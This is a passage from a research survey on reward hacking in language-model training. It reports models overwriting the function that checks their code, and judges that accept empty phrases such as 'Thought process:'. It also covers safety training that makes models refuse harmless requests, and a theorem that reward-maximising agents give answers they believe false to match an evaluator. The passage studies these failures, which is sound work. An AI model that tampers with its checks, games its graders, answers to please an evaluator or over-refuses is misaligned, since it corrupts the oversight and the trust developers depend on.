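Choosing among outputs can have the same effect without any training. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026), Khattar, Liu and colleagues sampled several candidate actions from a robot policy, scored them in a simulator with deliberate errors, and executed the highest-scoring one. On a task with a frying pan, increasing the candidates from 5 to 75 raised the predicted score of the chosen actions from 0.119 to 0.196, while their true score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. With more candidates, the highest-scoring action is more likely to be one that the simulator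 scores too highly.

Khattar and colleagues picked that task because it showed the effect clearly. Across all 60 cases, choosing among 75 candidates raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an accurate simulator. A flawed scorer can thus improve results on average and still worsen them on particular tasks.

### Refusals triggered by templates and keywords

Safety training contains similar coincidences. Developers want a model to refuse harmful requests. In the training data, those requests often contain words such as "exploit" and tend to appear inside a chat template, the fixed markers that surround a user's message. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, trained reasoning models with GRPO on a safety reward. To test whether the models relied on these cues, they measured how often the models refused harmless requests and how much the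 models' defence against harmful ones weakened without the template.

Over about the first 40 steps, the reward and refusals of harmless requests rose together, and the defence came to depend more on the template. Between steps 40 and 100, the defence depended less on the template, but refusals of harmless requests kept rising, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a shift towards relying on keywords. The reward then levelled off near 1 and the updates became very small. Almost every rollout earned full reward, as in the mathematics run that Wen and colleagues reproduced, so the reward could do little to correct the habits that earned it.

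The table gives results before and after this training.

| Model | Harmful requests resisted | Harmless requests refused | Loss of defence without the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 46% → 99.9% | 2% → 74% | 1 → 7 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 61% → 99.5% | 3% → 42% | −1 → 12 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 71% → 99.6% | 12% → 34% | 14 → 13 points |

A developer who looked only at the harmful requests would conclude that the training had worked almost perfectly. The evidence on templates is weaker than the evidence on refusals because Qwen3-4B already depended on the template before training, and training hardly changed that dependence.

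Liu and colleagues could weaken each habit without weakening the other. When they added harmless requests containing the sensitive words to the 7B model's training, refusals of harmless requests fell to 29%, but the loss of defence without the template grew to 13 points. When they trained the model to respond the same way without the template, that loss shrank to 3 points, but refusals of harmless requests stayed at 70%. This supports their view that templates and keywords act as separate shortcuts.

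These measurements concern the policy. The reward may have scored every training response correctly, since refusing a harmful request is correct even if a keyword triggered the refusal. If so, the failure is goal misgeneralization, and a more accurate reward on the same requests would not have prevented it.

### Judges that accept empty answers

A model acting as judge can make much cruder mistakes. It usually receives a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and decides whether the response matches the reference. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a fault in such judges when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept accepting the policy's responses even though they had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and often consisted only of an opening phrase such as "Solution" or "Thought process:".

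They then tested a range of judges on ten empty or formulaic responses. None of the responses contained an answer, so every acceptance was a false positive. The table shows the acceptance rates on a set of questions from many subjects.

| Judge | A blank space | "Thought process:" | "Let's solve this problem step by step." | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 76.8% | 73.0% | 59.8% | 66.2% |
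| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.7% | 67.0% | 70.5% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 28.9% | 23.8% | 10.4% |
| o1 | 0.3% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 4.1% | 0.7% |

With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, a policy that solves 40% of these questions would get more reward by writing only "Thought process:". o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 accept the phrase much less often, but o1 still accepted it on 10.8% of questions from another dataset. When a policy can't solve a question, even a 10.8% chance of acceptance makes the phrase its best available response. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates do not describe current models.

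Researchers usually test a judge by measuring how well it agrees with people, or with a trusted model such as GPT-4o, on ordinary responses. This test can miss a judge's tendency to accept empty answers, because policies rarely give such answers before training rewards them. Zhao and colleagues largely removed this tendency by training judges on 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers, and the retrained judges still agreed closely with people on ordinary responses.

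Larger judges were often more vulnerable, and neither asking the judge to reason first nor taking a majority vote gave reliable protection. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped substantially, possibly because a judge that sees the question sometimes solves it and compares its own answer, instead of the policy's, with the reference.

### Means mistaken for ends

A reward model can also be wrong even when people choose sensibly and the model fits their choices as well as possible. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables, when it could have looked for a healthier ice cream.

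Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use this example to distinguish a state's reward from its value. The reward is what a person gets from being in the state, and the value also counts the rewards that are likely to follow. They then analyse a world with three states. The common state has a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave it has only a small chance of success. A successful attempt leads to the instrumental goal, which has a reward of −1. From there the agent can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward and leads back to the common state.

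Suppose attempts to leave the common state succeed 1% of the time and the terminal goal is worth 103. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 103 − 1 = 102, or 1 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. The instrumental goal still has a high value because reaching it saves about 100 steps of waiting, each worth 1 on average. The last column of the table shows a reward made of 95% true reward and 5% value.

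| State | True reward | Value compared with the common state | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 100 | 4.05 |
| Terminal goal | 103 | 102 | 102.95 |

Under the mixed reward, staying at the instrumental goal earns 4.05 per step. The full cycle earns 107 in 102 steps, or about 1.05 per step, so a policy that maximizes the mixed reward stays at the instrumental goal and gets the worst true result. With these numbers, a mixture with just over 2% value is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has the same effect if the terminal reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

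Ordinary reward learning can produce such a mixture. When people compare two short episodes, they may consider where each one leads, but in the standard model, they count only the rewards within it. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the best-fitting reward equals the value plus a constant. In the three-state world, when the terminal reward exceeds a threshold (about 1.01 with the numbers above), a policy that maximizes this best-fitting reward stays at the instrumental goal, which is the worst available policy.

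The proofs assume that people know the exact value of every state, and the severe failure is proved only for this small world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble where highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and where a valuable but unpleasant state is easy to stay in. Rewarding the agent for changes in value would avoid the trap, because an agent that stays put would gain nothing.

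### Graders with predictable mistakes

A more accurate reward model would not help if the people or programs supplying the judgements make mistakes that the policy can predict. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case mathematically for the problem of training an AI system to report what it believes, including about facts its developers can't observe.

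In their model, an agent answers a question about some fact, and an evaluator makes its own best guess from the information it has. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's guess and 0 otherwise. An honest answer is the one the agent considers most likely to be true. The evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, in some training situation, the answer most likely to be true given the agent's information differs from the answer most likely to match the evaluator's guess. An agent is robustly capable if it maximizes its expected reward in every situation considered.

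Their Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because it predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of the truth. Suppose an agent must say whether a program is correct, and the human engineer who evaluates its answer tends to overlook a certain kind of bug. For one program, the agent's information implies a 90% chance that the bug is present and an 80% chance that the engineer will call the program correct. Answering "correct" earns an average reward of 0.8 and answering "incorrect" earns 0.2, so an agent that maximizes reward gives the answer it believes to be false.

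The proof must also show that the agent's beliefs about the truth are accurate. Friedl and colleagues rely on an earlier result that an agent able to adapt to every change in its environment must have learned an accurate causal model of it. Such an agent assigns the right probabilities to the truth as well as to the verdict. The theorem they cite for this step also requires that the agent's information fully determine the truth, but Theorem 5.1 does not state this condition. The gap looks repairable, since an agent with an exact model would compute the right probabilities even without it.

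Friedl and colleagues distinguish learnable mistakes from noise, which may leave honesty as the best policy. If the engineer instead gave the wrong verdict at random 20% of the time, a program with a 90% chance of being faulty would be judged incorrect with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the agent would do better to answer honestly. But noise that favors one verdict can count as learnable under their definition. Suppose the engineer never rejects a correct program and passes 40% of faulty ones at random. If a program has a 60% chance of being faulty, the engineer passes it with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, so the agent does better to call it correct.

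Several assumptions limit what the theorem implies for real training. Real policies are not optimal in every situation, and a policy that never tries the answers an evaluator wrongly accepts can't learn to give them. Under the theorem's strict definition of honesty, one kind of dishonest answer makes the whole agent dishonest. If an evaluator is predictably wrong on 1% of questions and right on the rest, an agent that predicts its verdicts still tells the truth on the other 99%. The theorem also assumes that the agent's answer affects only its reward. This excludes persuading the evaluator, which would probably make the problem worse.

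The collapsed run that Zhao and colleagues describe shows that a policy far from optimal can also learn to exploit a grader's mistakes. Their policy only had to produce a phrase that the judge accepted often enough for training to reinforce it, which didn't require an accurate model of the world.

Removing every mistake from the training data would not guarantee honesty either. Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator that is always right in training but wrong in some other situation. An agent that tells the truth and one that predicts the evaluator's verdict then earn identical rewards throughout training, so a method that does not favour one equally capable agent over another may produce either. The theorem does not give the probability of getting the agent that predicts verdicts, and it does not cover methods that favour honest agents using more than their behaviour, such as by inspecting a model's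 internal workings.

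## Uninformative rewards that still raise scores

A grader that rewards length or an opening phrase still responds to something in the output, but test scores may rise even when the reward ignores the output completely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model with rewards assigned by coin flip, and its score on a standard mathematics benchmark rose by more than 20 percentage points.

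### Five rewards for one model

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialized in mathematics. They used GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem on a public collection of problems called DeepScaleR, and varied only the rule that gave each rollout a reward of 1 or 0. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. The table gives the change in this score after 300 training steps.

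| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| An answer that matched the key | 29.1 |
| An answer that matched the starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| An answer that matched a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Any rollout, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any rollout with something in the answer box | 13.8 |

The versions of the paper differ slightly. The figures for correct answers and random rewards come from the abstract of the latest version, which Shao and colleagues posted in February 2026, and the other three figures come from the June 2025 version.

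Rewarding matches to the wrong labels could still favor useful behavior. The labels were the starting model's most common answers on problems where that answer was wrong. Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close to the correct answer, so the reward often went to mostly sound reasoning with a small mistake. A rollout also had to state a readable answer to match any label. Neither effect is possible with the random reward, because it doesn't depend on the output.

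On AIME 2024, which is much harder, correct answers brought a gain of 15.3 points and random rewards 10.2.

Shao and colleagues repeated the runs on nine more models, and most did not respond this way. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math model also gained from random rewards, though only after about 100 steps. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Two OLMo2 models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers, and the Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse when the reward was random, based on format or given for wrong answers. They also tested two published methods that train with very little supervision, one using the model's majority answers as labels and the other using a single problem. Both methods worked on Qwen models and, with few exceptions, failed on the rest.

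### How clipping could give noise a direction

A random reward has an expected advantage of zero for every rollout. When most answers are correct, most of the rewarded answers are correct, but so are most of the penalized ones, and the two effects cancel. Each batch still shifts the policy by chance, but these shifts should average out over many batches.

Shao and colleagues trace the direction to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one batch can move the policy. The algorithm samples a batch of rollouts and makes several updates from it, eight in these runs. At each update, it divides a token's current probability by its probability when the rollouts were sampled. This ratio starts at 1, and the limits in these runs were 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, the algorithm stops pushing the token's probability up, and below 0.8, it stops pushing it down. It can always push the probability back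 towards its starting value.

Random rewards push a token's probability up and down equally on average, so the pushes cancel while the probability ratio stays between the clipping limits. Above the upper limit, clipping removes the upward pushes, and below the lower limit it removes the downward ones. On average, the remaining pushes return the ratio to the permitted range.

The range in which a token's probability can move before clipping pushes it back is much wider for likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.02 may move between 0.016 and 0.024, so clipping pushes it down after a rise of less than half a percentage point. Any token that starts above about 0.83 has an upper limit greater than 1, which no probability can reach. For a token at 0.85, the limit is 1.02. Clipping can push these tokens up if they fall too far, but never down. Shao and colleagues argue that this asymmetry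 gradually concentrates the policy on outputs that were already likely.

Their measurements fit this explanation. The average probability the model assigned to the tokens it wrote rose during training with clipping and stayed about level without it. They also disabled clipping in three ways. One removed the rule from the code, and the other two changed the batch sizes so that each batch was used for a single update and the ratio stayed at 1. Random rewards did not reliably raise scores in any of the three cases.

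The test has weaknesses, however. Without the rule, results varied widely from run to run, and some runs reached high accuracy by chance. The runs with altered batch sizes were stable, but they made only an eighth as many updates, so the policy had fewer chances to change.

The frequency of the reward mattered surprisingly little. Giving a reward of 1 to 70%, 50%, 30% or even 0.1% of rollouts eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points, while never giving one changed nothing. At 0.1%, only about one in 63 groups of 16 rollouts contains a reward. Each batch covered 64 problems, so the whole update typically came from a single problem.

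### A habit that happens to help

Concentrating a policy on its existing habits raises the score only if those habits are associated with correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had such a habit. In 65% of its answers to MATH-500, it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning. It could not run the code and wrote the supposed output itself. In one example, when asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, gave the "output" as 10.816653826391969, which is correct to 14 decimal places, and then gave the correct answer, 3√13. Shao and colleagues conjecture that the model had seen many such solutions in pretraining.

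They also tested what happened when they forced untrained models to begin with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Overall accuracy, before → after forcing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65% | 61% | 28% | 49% → 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 54% | 53% | 17% | 36% → 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 40% | 62% | 42% → 22% |
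| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98% | 21% | 40% | 21% → 19% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | – | 37% → 15% |

(For Qwen2.5-Math-7B without code, the paper gives 28% in one place and 35% in another. Only 28% fits the overall accuracy.)

Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 96%. After 150 steps, accuracy had risen from 24% to 69% on questions where the model switched from words to code, but had slipped from 61% to 58% where it had used code from the start. The switches accounted for roughly four fifths of the improvement at that point. Under correct rewards, the share of code also rose at first, but it fell again as the model got better at reasoning in words, so the model seems to have learned something from correct rewards that it did not learn from random ones.

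Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" raised scores for the Qwen2.5-Math models but helped the other models little. The same word had ruined training in Egashira and colleagues' experiments on decimal sums. When a rollout had to avoid Python as well as fill the answer box to earn the reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving. The same requirement turned a loss into a gain of 8.9 points for OLMo2-7B-SFT, whose code was mostly wrong.

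Code explains only part of the gains. With code banned, the wrong-label reward still raised MATH-500 scores as much as it had without the ban, though it helped less on harder tests. A reward for avoiding repetition also helped the Qwen2.5-Math models, which tend to loop.

### Questions the model had already seen

If benchmark questions were in the pretraining data, random rewards might just bring out memorized answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) by giving models only the first part of a question. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and then gave the correct answer, 7, while Llama3.1-8B produced a different question.

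The next table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a question exactly from its first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen many of the MATH-500 questions, but it is less directly linked to the effect of random rewards. Wu and colleagues add that the model's responses before and after training shared more wording on MATH-500 than on new problems, as one would expect if training mostly made stored text easier to retrieve.

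*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the retrieval to particular layers, which it says switch the model from reasoning to memory. But it counts a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right immediately afterwards. The model's answer could also become correct because it started writing code or putting its answer in the box, so this criterion partly assumes the paper's conclusion.

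### A low starting score

Part of the gain may come from underestimating the untrained model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including the one by Shao and colleagues, and found that most reported starting scores well below those in Qwen's own releases or in standardized evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when measured properly. They attribute the low starting scores to prompts, sampling settings, limits on output length and programs that failed to read the answer. Training can overcome such problems without making the model better at mathematics.

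Shao and colleagues' own appendix supports the criticism. They tried several prompts on the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% with the default prompt, between 56% and 63% with three others, and 68.8% with a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum" filler text. The filler raised the score by 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards. Readable answers explain only part of the gain, because another prompt produced a higher share of them (93% compared with 84%) but a lower accuracy of 61.6%.

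Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template sharply lowered the scores of the untrained Qwen base models. Without the template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions when shown only the first 60% of each question's text. That is higher than the score Shao and colleagues had measured on complete questions with the default prompt. In Wu and colleagues' replication, most of the apparent gain from training only brought the model up to the level the starting model had already reached without the template.

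### The dispute over clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) agree in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping makes a policy more concentrated, but deny that this explains the higher scores. They derive an upper bound on how much clipping can change the training objective and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. The bound shrinks as the update gets smaller, but it grows as the smallest token probability falls. With a large vocabulary that probability is tiny, so the bound may be very loose.

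They also find that clipping under random rewards lowers entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability, but that lower entropy alone does not guarantee better results. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses random rewards to isolate the effect of clipping, and reports that the upper clipping limit lowers entropy while the lower limit raises it.

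Shao and colleagues also think that concentration helps only a model whose preferred habits are good, so the two accounts are closer on this point than they look. They disagree more about which models improve. Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, and conclude that leaked questions can't be the whole explanation. Some of their models had learned from the outputs of stronger models, so their Llama results may not directly contradict the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues also relied mainly on MATH-500.

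Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

### Fresh problems

The explanations make different predictions for problems that the model can't have seen.

| Explanation | Prediction for fresh problems |
|---|---|
| Random rewards strengthen a useful habit | Scores rise wherever the habit helps |
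| Random rewards bring out remembered answers | Scores do not rise |
| The tests understated the starting model | Scores rise under the same poor prompt, but not above the starting model's score under a good one |

AIME 2025 appeared after the release of every model that Shao and colleagues tested. The gains from rewards other than correct answers largely disappeared on this test. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points, compared with a gain of 10.2 points from random rewards on AIME 2024. Rewarding correct answers still produced clearly larger gains. Each year's test has only 30 questions, so differences of less than about 2 points mean little.

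Wu and colleagues instead trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on new problems, which were long arithmetic expressions that a program generated from random numbers and operations. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily, beyond what the starting model could reach in repeated attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Inverted rewards, which gave 1 to every wrong answer and 0 to every right one, quickly damaged the model's ability.

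Both results favour memory over a general improvement in reasoning. The arithmetic result, at least, is weaker evidence against the habit explanation, because writing a long expression in Python without running it leaves all the calculation to do. The code habit may therefore not help with arithmetic even if it helps on ordinary competition problems.

Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar benchmark questions changed. This is evidence against recall of answers alone, because a remembered answer would then be wrong. When the same questions came with a different story, the model stopped writing code. It may have memorized ways of solving questions with familiar wording, in which case its habit of writing code and the leaked data are parts of the same explanation. A decisive test would need new problems of the kind where code helps, and a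 starting score measured with several prompts.

### The comparison that isolates the reward

The run trained with correct answers gained 29.1 points. The random-reward run gained 21.4 without any information about the answers, which leaves 7.7 that depended on the answer key. A developer who saw only the first run would credit the key with all 29.1. For the OLMo2 models, whose scores hardly moved under random rewards, nearly all of the gain depended on the key. The subtraction is only approximate, because two runs can approach the same maximum score in different ways.

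The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running such controls routinely and testing on several model families. The control should use the same starting model, problems, algorithm and number of updates as the real run, and both runs should be repeated several times. An exact control would randomly shuffle the rewards within each group of rollouts. This would keep the number of successes and the size of the advantages the same and remove only the connection between rewards and outputs. Both trained models should be tested on new problems, alongside the starting model with a good prompt.

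*TR-ICRL* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a method that never changes the model's parameters, but puts messages about reward into the prompt and lets the model try again. With spurious messages, Qwen2.5-7B still did better than the plain model, perhaps because being told that it was wrong made it reconsider hard questions. It did better still with the method's own messages, which are based on majority agreement. Clipping can't have caused the improvement from spurious messages, because there were no updates to clip. A control run for one training method therefore can't replace a control run for another.

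A signal that beats the random reward carried some useful information, but that information may not be about the intended property. For example, the first-row rule for the medal tables would easily beat a coin flip. A developer can check whether a reward contributed more than a suspected shortcut by training another copy of the model on the shortcut alone, as Singhal and colleagues did with length, and comparing the two.

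## Whether a lucky success is a good training outcome

Agarwal and colleagues, who devised the medal-table example, tested how lucky successes affect a policy by training agents to navigate mazes. Some agents learned only from routes that followed an instruction, and others learned from a mixture that included lucky routes. Both groups succeeded almost every time in training, but the agents trained on the mixture did much worse in new mazes.

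### Lucky routes through a maze

Each maze was a 7-by-7 grid with 14 deadly traps and a goal in one corner. The agent could not see the maze. It received a list of directions describing a safe route, and it earned a reward of 1 if it reached the goal within a set number of steps.

Suppose the instruction is "Right Up Up Right". An agent that goes right, up, up and right has followed it. An agent that goes up, right, right and up ends on the same square, and if it meets no trap on the way, it earns the same reward. (In the experiment the directions came in reverse order, which made the task harder.)

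Agarwal and colleagues generated 300 mazes and used 80% of them for training and the rest for validation. For each maze, they gave every agent a stored route that followed the instruction, so that differences in exploration would not affect the comparison. They also gave some agents a fixed number of routes that reached the goal without following the instruction. The table gives the average success over five runs. BoRL and MeRL are two ways of learning an extra reward that discounts lucky routes.

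| Routes used in training | Training mazes | Validation mazes | 300 new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only routes that follow the instruction | about 100% | 95.7% | 92.6% |
| The same plus lucky routes | about 100% | 73.0% | 69.8% |
| The same plus lucky routes, with BoRL | about 100% | 75.3% | 72.3% |
| The same plus lucky routes, with MeRL | about 100% | 83.0% | 74.5% |

The 23-point gap in new mazes did not show up in the training scores. In a training maze, an agent can earn the full reward by reproducing any of the stored routes. The same rule connects each instruction to the routes that follow it, and that rule also works in new mazes. The lucky routes share no such rule, so an agent that learns them probably has to memorize more.

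Every training maze also had a sound route in storage, so the experiment measures the harm from keeping lucky successes when sound ones are available. It doesn't cover tasks where a policy has only lucky successes to learn from.

### A learned reward that discounts luck

MeRL (Meta Reward-Learning) adds an auxiliary reward that ranks the successful outputs, while failed outputs still get 0. This reward is a weighted sum of features that compare the output with the task. In the maze, one feature checks whether the route contains as many steps to the right as the instruction contains the word "Right". That feature can't distinguish "right, up, up, right" from "up, right, right, up", because both have two steps to the right. Other features count pairs of moves, and those counts can differ between the two routes.

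Nobody tells the algorithm which features matter. It learns their weights φ together with the policy's parameters θ, in two nested loops:

- The inner loop updates the policy on the stored training routes, with the auxiliary reward as the score: θ′ = θ + α∇θ J_train(θ, φ).
- The outer loop scores the updated policy on the validation mazes with the original reward. It works out how a small change in each weight would have altered that score by altering the inner update, and moves the weights in the direction that raises it: φ′ = φ + β∇φ J_val(θ′(φ)).

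Here α and β are step sizes, and J_train and J_val are the scores that the two loops are meant to raise. BoRL has the same aim but doesn't use gradients. It picks a set of weights, trains a policy with them, records the validation accuracy and uses the record to choose the next set.

Like the training reward, the validation reward counts lucky routes as successes. MeRL can still work because a policy that has learned from lucky routes reaches the goal less often in mazes it hasn't trained on. The method therefore needs validation tasks on which the shortcut fails. If the gold leader also led in silver on every validation table, a policy that always picked the gold leader would score perfectly, and the outer loop would get no signal to change the weights.

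In new mazes, MeRL closed about a fifth of the gap (4.7 of 22.8 points). It gained 10 points on the 60 validation mazes used to select the weights, so the weights may partly have overfitted to those mazes.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested MeRL on questions about real tables. Accuracy rose from 42.9% to 44.1% on the WikiTableQuestions dataset and from 72.4% to 74.8% on WikiSQL. Part of each gain came from a wider search for successful programs, and the auxiliary reward added 0.8 and 0.6 points respectively. One feature of that reward was how many of the columns named in the question a program used, which would favour the silver program in the medal example.

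Policies trained with and without MeRL's auxiliary reward both earned full reward on two questions, but the programs generated without the auxiliary reward were right only by accident. For a question about which tree was the most dense in India, the policy trained without it picked the densest tree in the whole table, which happened to grow in India. The MeRL policy selected the Indian trees first. For a question about how many languages had at least 20,000 speakers, the policy trained without the auxiliary reward counted those with more than 20,000, which gave the right number only because no language had exactly 20,000.

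### When every training output is acceptable

A developer who could read the maze routes would at least see that the lucky ones ignored the instruction. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers whose final results had no visible fault. They gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems with some tests, one of which was wrong, so code could pass every test only if it included a special case for the wrong one. The prompt instructed the model to pass the tests even if that required special cases, and the model wrote them 28% of the time.

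Azarbal and colleagues sampled ten answers to each problem, selected those without special cases, and checked them with a model judge and by hand. That left 146 answers with honest code. But in the reasoning before the code, half of these answers mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong.

One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, and its faulty test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. In its reasoning, the model identified the mistake, considered a condition that would satisfy the test, and then settled on the correct logic. On a similar problem about the largest of three numbers, the model concluded that the function should sometimes return the first number in order to satisfy the tests, but it then wrote code that returned the largest number. This was a lucky success, because the stated plan would have produced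 a faulty function.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the 146 answers but removed the instruction that had encouraged special cases. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model wrote special cases significantly more often than before. When they trained it on its own honest answers and kept the instruction, the rate fell.

Their explanation is that the model learned to think about passing tests without being told to, and that this thinking led to special cases. They also considered subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they don't openly express it. This effect should mostly disappear when the two models have different origins, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. Afterwards, GPT-4o wrote more special cases, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started at high rates, wrote fewer. But every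 model wrote more of them after training without the instruction than after training with it, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation.

Azarbal and colleagues trained the model to imitate filtered outputs, as in STaR, rather than using reinforcement learning. Their dataset was small and covered one kind of task. They did not train a model on the code alone, which would have tested more directly whether the reasoning was responsible, and they doubt that this mechanism explains reward hacking in leading models. A commenter on the post added that although the training and test problems came from the same source, the filter had removed every special case from the training answers, while nothing removed them at test time.

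*Steering RL Training* describes a related pattern in reinforcement learning runs where Qwen3-4B could earn reward by overwriting the function that evaluated its code. The model discovered this loophole after about 80 to 100 steps. By the end, it tried to overwrite the function in nearly all its responses, including those whose answers were correct and would have passed anyway. In some runs, it first gave correct answers while also attempting to tamper, then later gave answers that relied on the tampering. Because tampering itself earned reward, these runs don't isolate the effect of the correct answers, but they show that a bad habit can spread to responses that are otherwise correct.

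Hu, Wright and colleagues report in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that training on documents that discussed a model's tendency to hack, without demonstrating it, could raise or lower the amount of hacking. They describe the work as preliminary.

### Judging by the outcome

One view of these results is that a developer should still reward any output that has the intended property, however the policy produced it. If people want the outcome, the method matters only when it fails, and a method that fails will lose reward. Wen and colleagues' theorem suggests that the silver program should eventually replace a gold program that fails on some of the training tables.

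Lucky successes may also help early in training, when a policy may produce so few sound successes that rejecting the lucky ones would leave it with almost nothing to learn from. FAPO's experiments support this, since flawed positives helped early in training and hindered it later. Agarwal and colleagues also gained from collecting lucky successes. Before the main training, they trained a separate policy to spread its probability evenly over every successful program found so far, spurious or not. This found more successful programs, and training the main policy on the larger collection raised accuracy by 0.4 points on WikiTableQuestions and 1.8 on WikiSQL. The larger collection helped because the main policy could then choose among the programs, so the result doesn't show that reinforcing all of them equally would have worked as well.

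Averaging can correct a shortcut only if the shortcut sometimes fails in training. The maze agents earned full reward on nearly every training maze whether or not they had learned from lucky routes, so further training on those mazes would have done little to change them. In CoinRun, an older and purer case, the coin was always on the right in training. Langosco and colleagues showed in 2022 that the trained agents often ran past a coin placed elsewhere, even though they had actually got the coin in every training success.

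Someone who judges training by its outcomes can reply that the training tasks were too narrow, and that good outcomes are enough if they cover a wide enough range of tasks. Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became much rarer when they placed the coin at random in a few percent of the training levels. The difference between the maze agents is also a difference in outcomes, and it appeared as soon as someone tried new mazes.

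That position is defensible, but it is no longer the view that a single good outcome is enough. The tasks must include some on which the shortcut and the sound method give different results, and a developer who hasn't thought of the shortcut may not include them. Some of these tasks may also be too rare or too dangerous to use in training.

### Judging by competence

Another view holds that an output deserves reward only if it succeeds because of the policy's competence. Philosophers have studied a similar idea for more than sixty years, because a belief can also be true by luck.

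In 1963 Edmund Gettier described a man, Smith, who has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the person who gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith himself gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins too. His belief is true and well supported, but most philosophers deny that he knows it. A policy can be in a similar position if it answers questions about silver by finding the gold leader, and the gold leader has also led in silver on every table it has seen. The policy then has an excellent record, but its next correct answer still depends on a coincidence. Flawed positives are usually worse than Gettier's case, since Smith's reasoning starts from a false premise but contains no invalid step.

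In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick proposed that knowing something by a certain method requires two conditions beyond true belief. Under the first, which philosophers call sensitivity, the person would not believe the claim if it were false and they used the same method. Under the second, called adherence, the person would still believe the claim if it were true in slightly different circumstances and they used the same method.

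Both conditions apply to a reward signal if "believes" is replaced with "gives a reward of 1". A sensitive signal would not give the reward if the output lacked the intended property, and an adherent one would give it whenever the property was present. The first-row rule for the medal tables fails both conditions, because it would still reward "USA" and reject "China" if China had led in silver.

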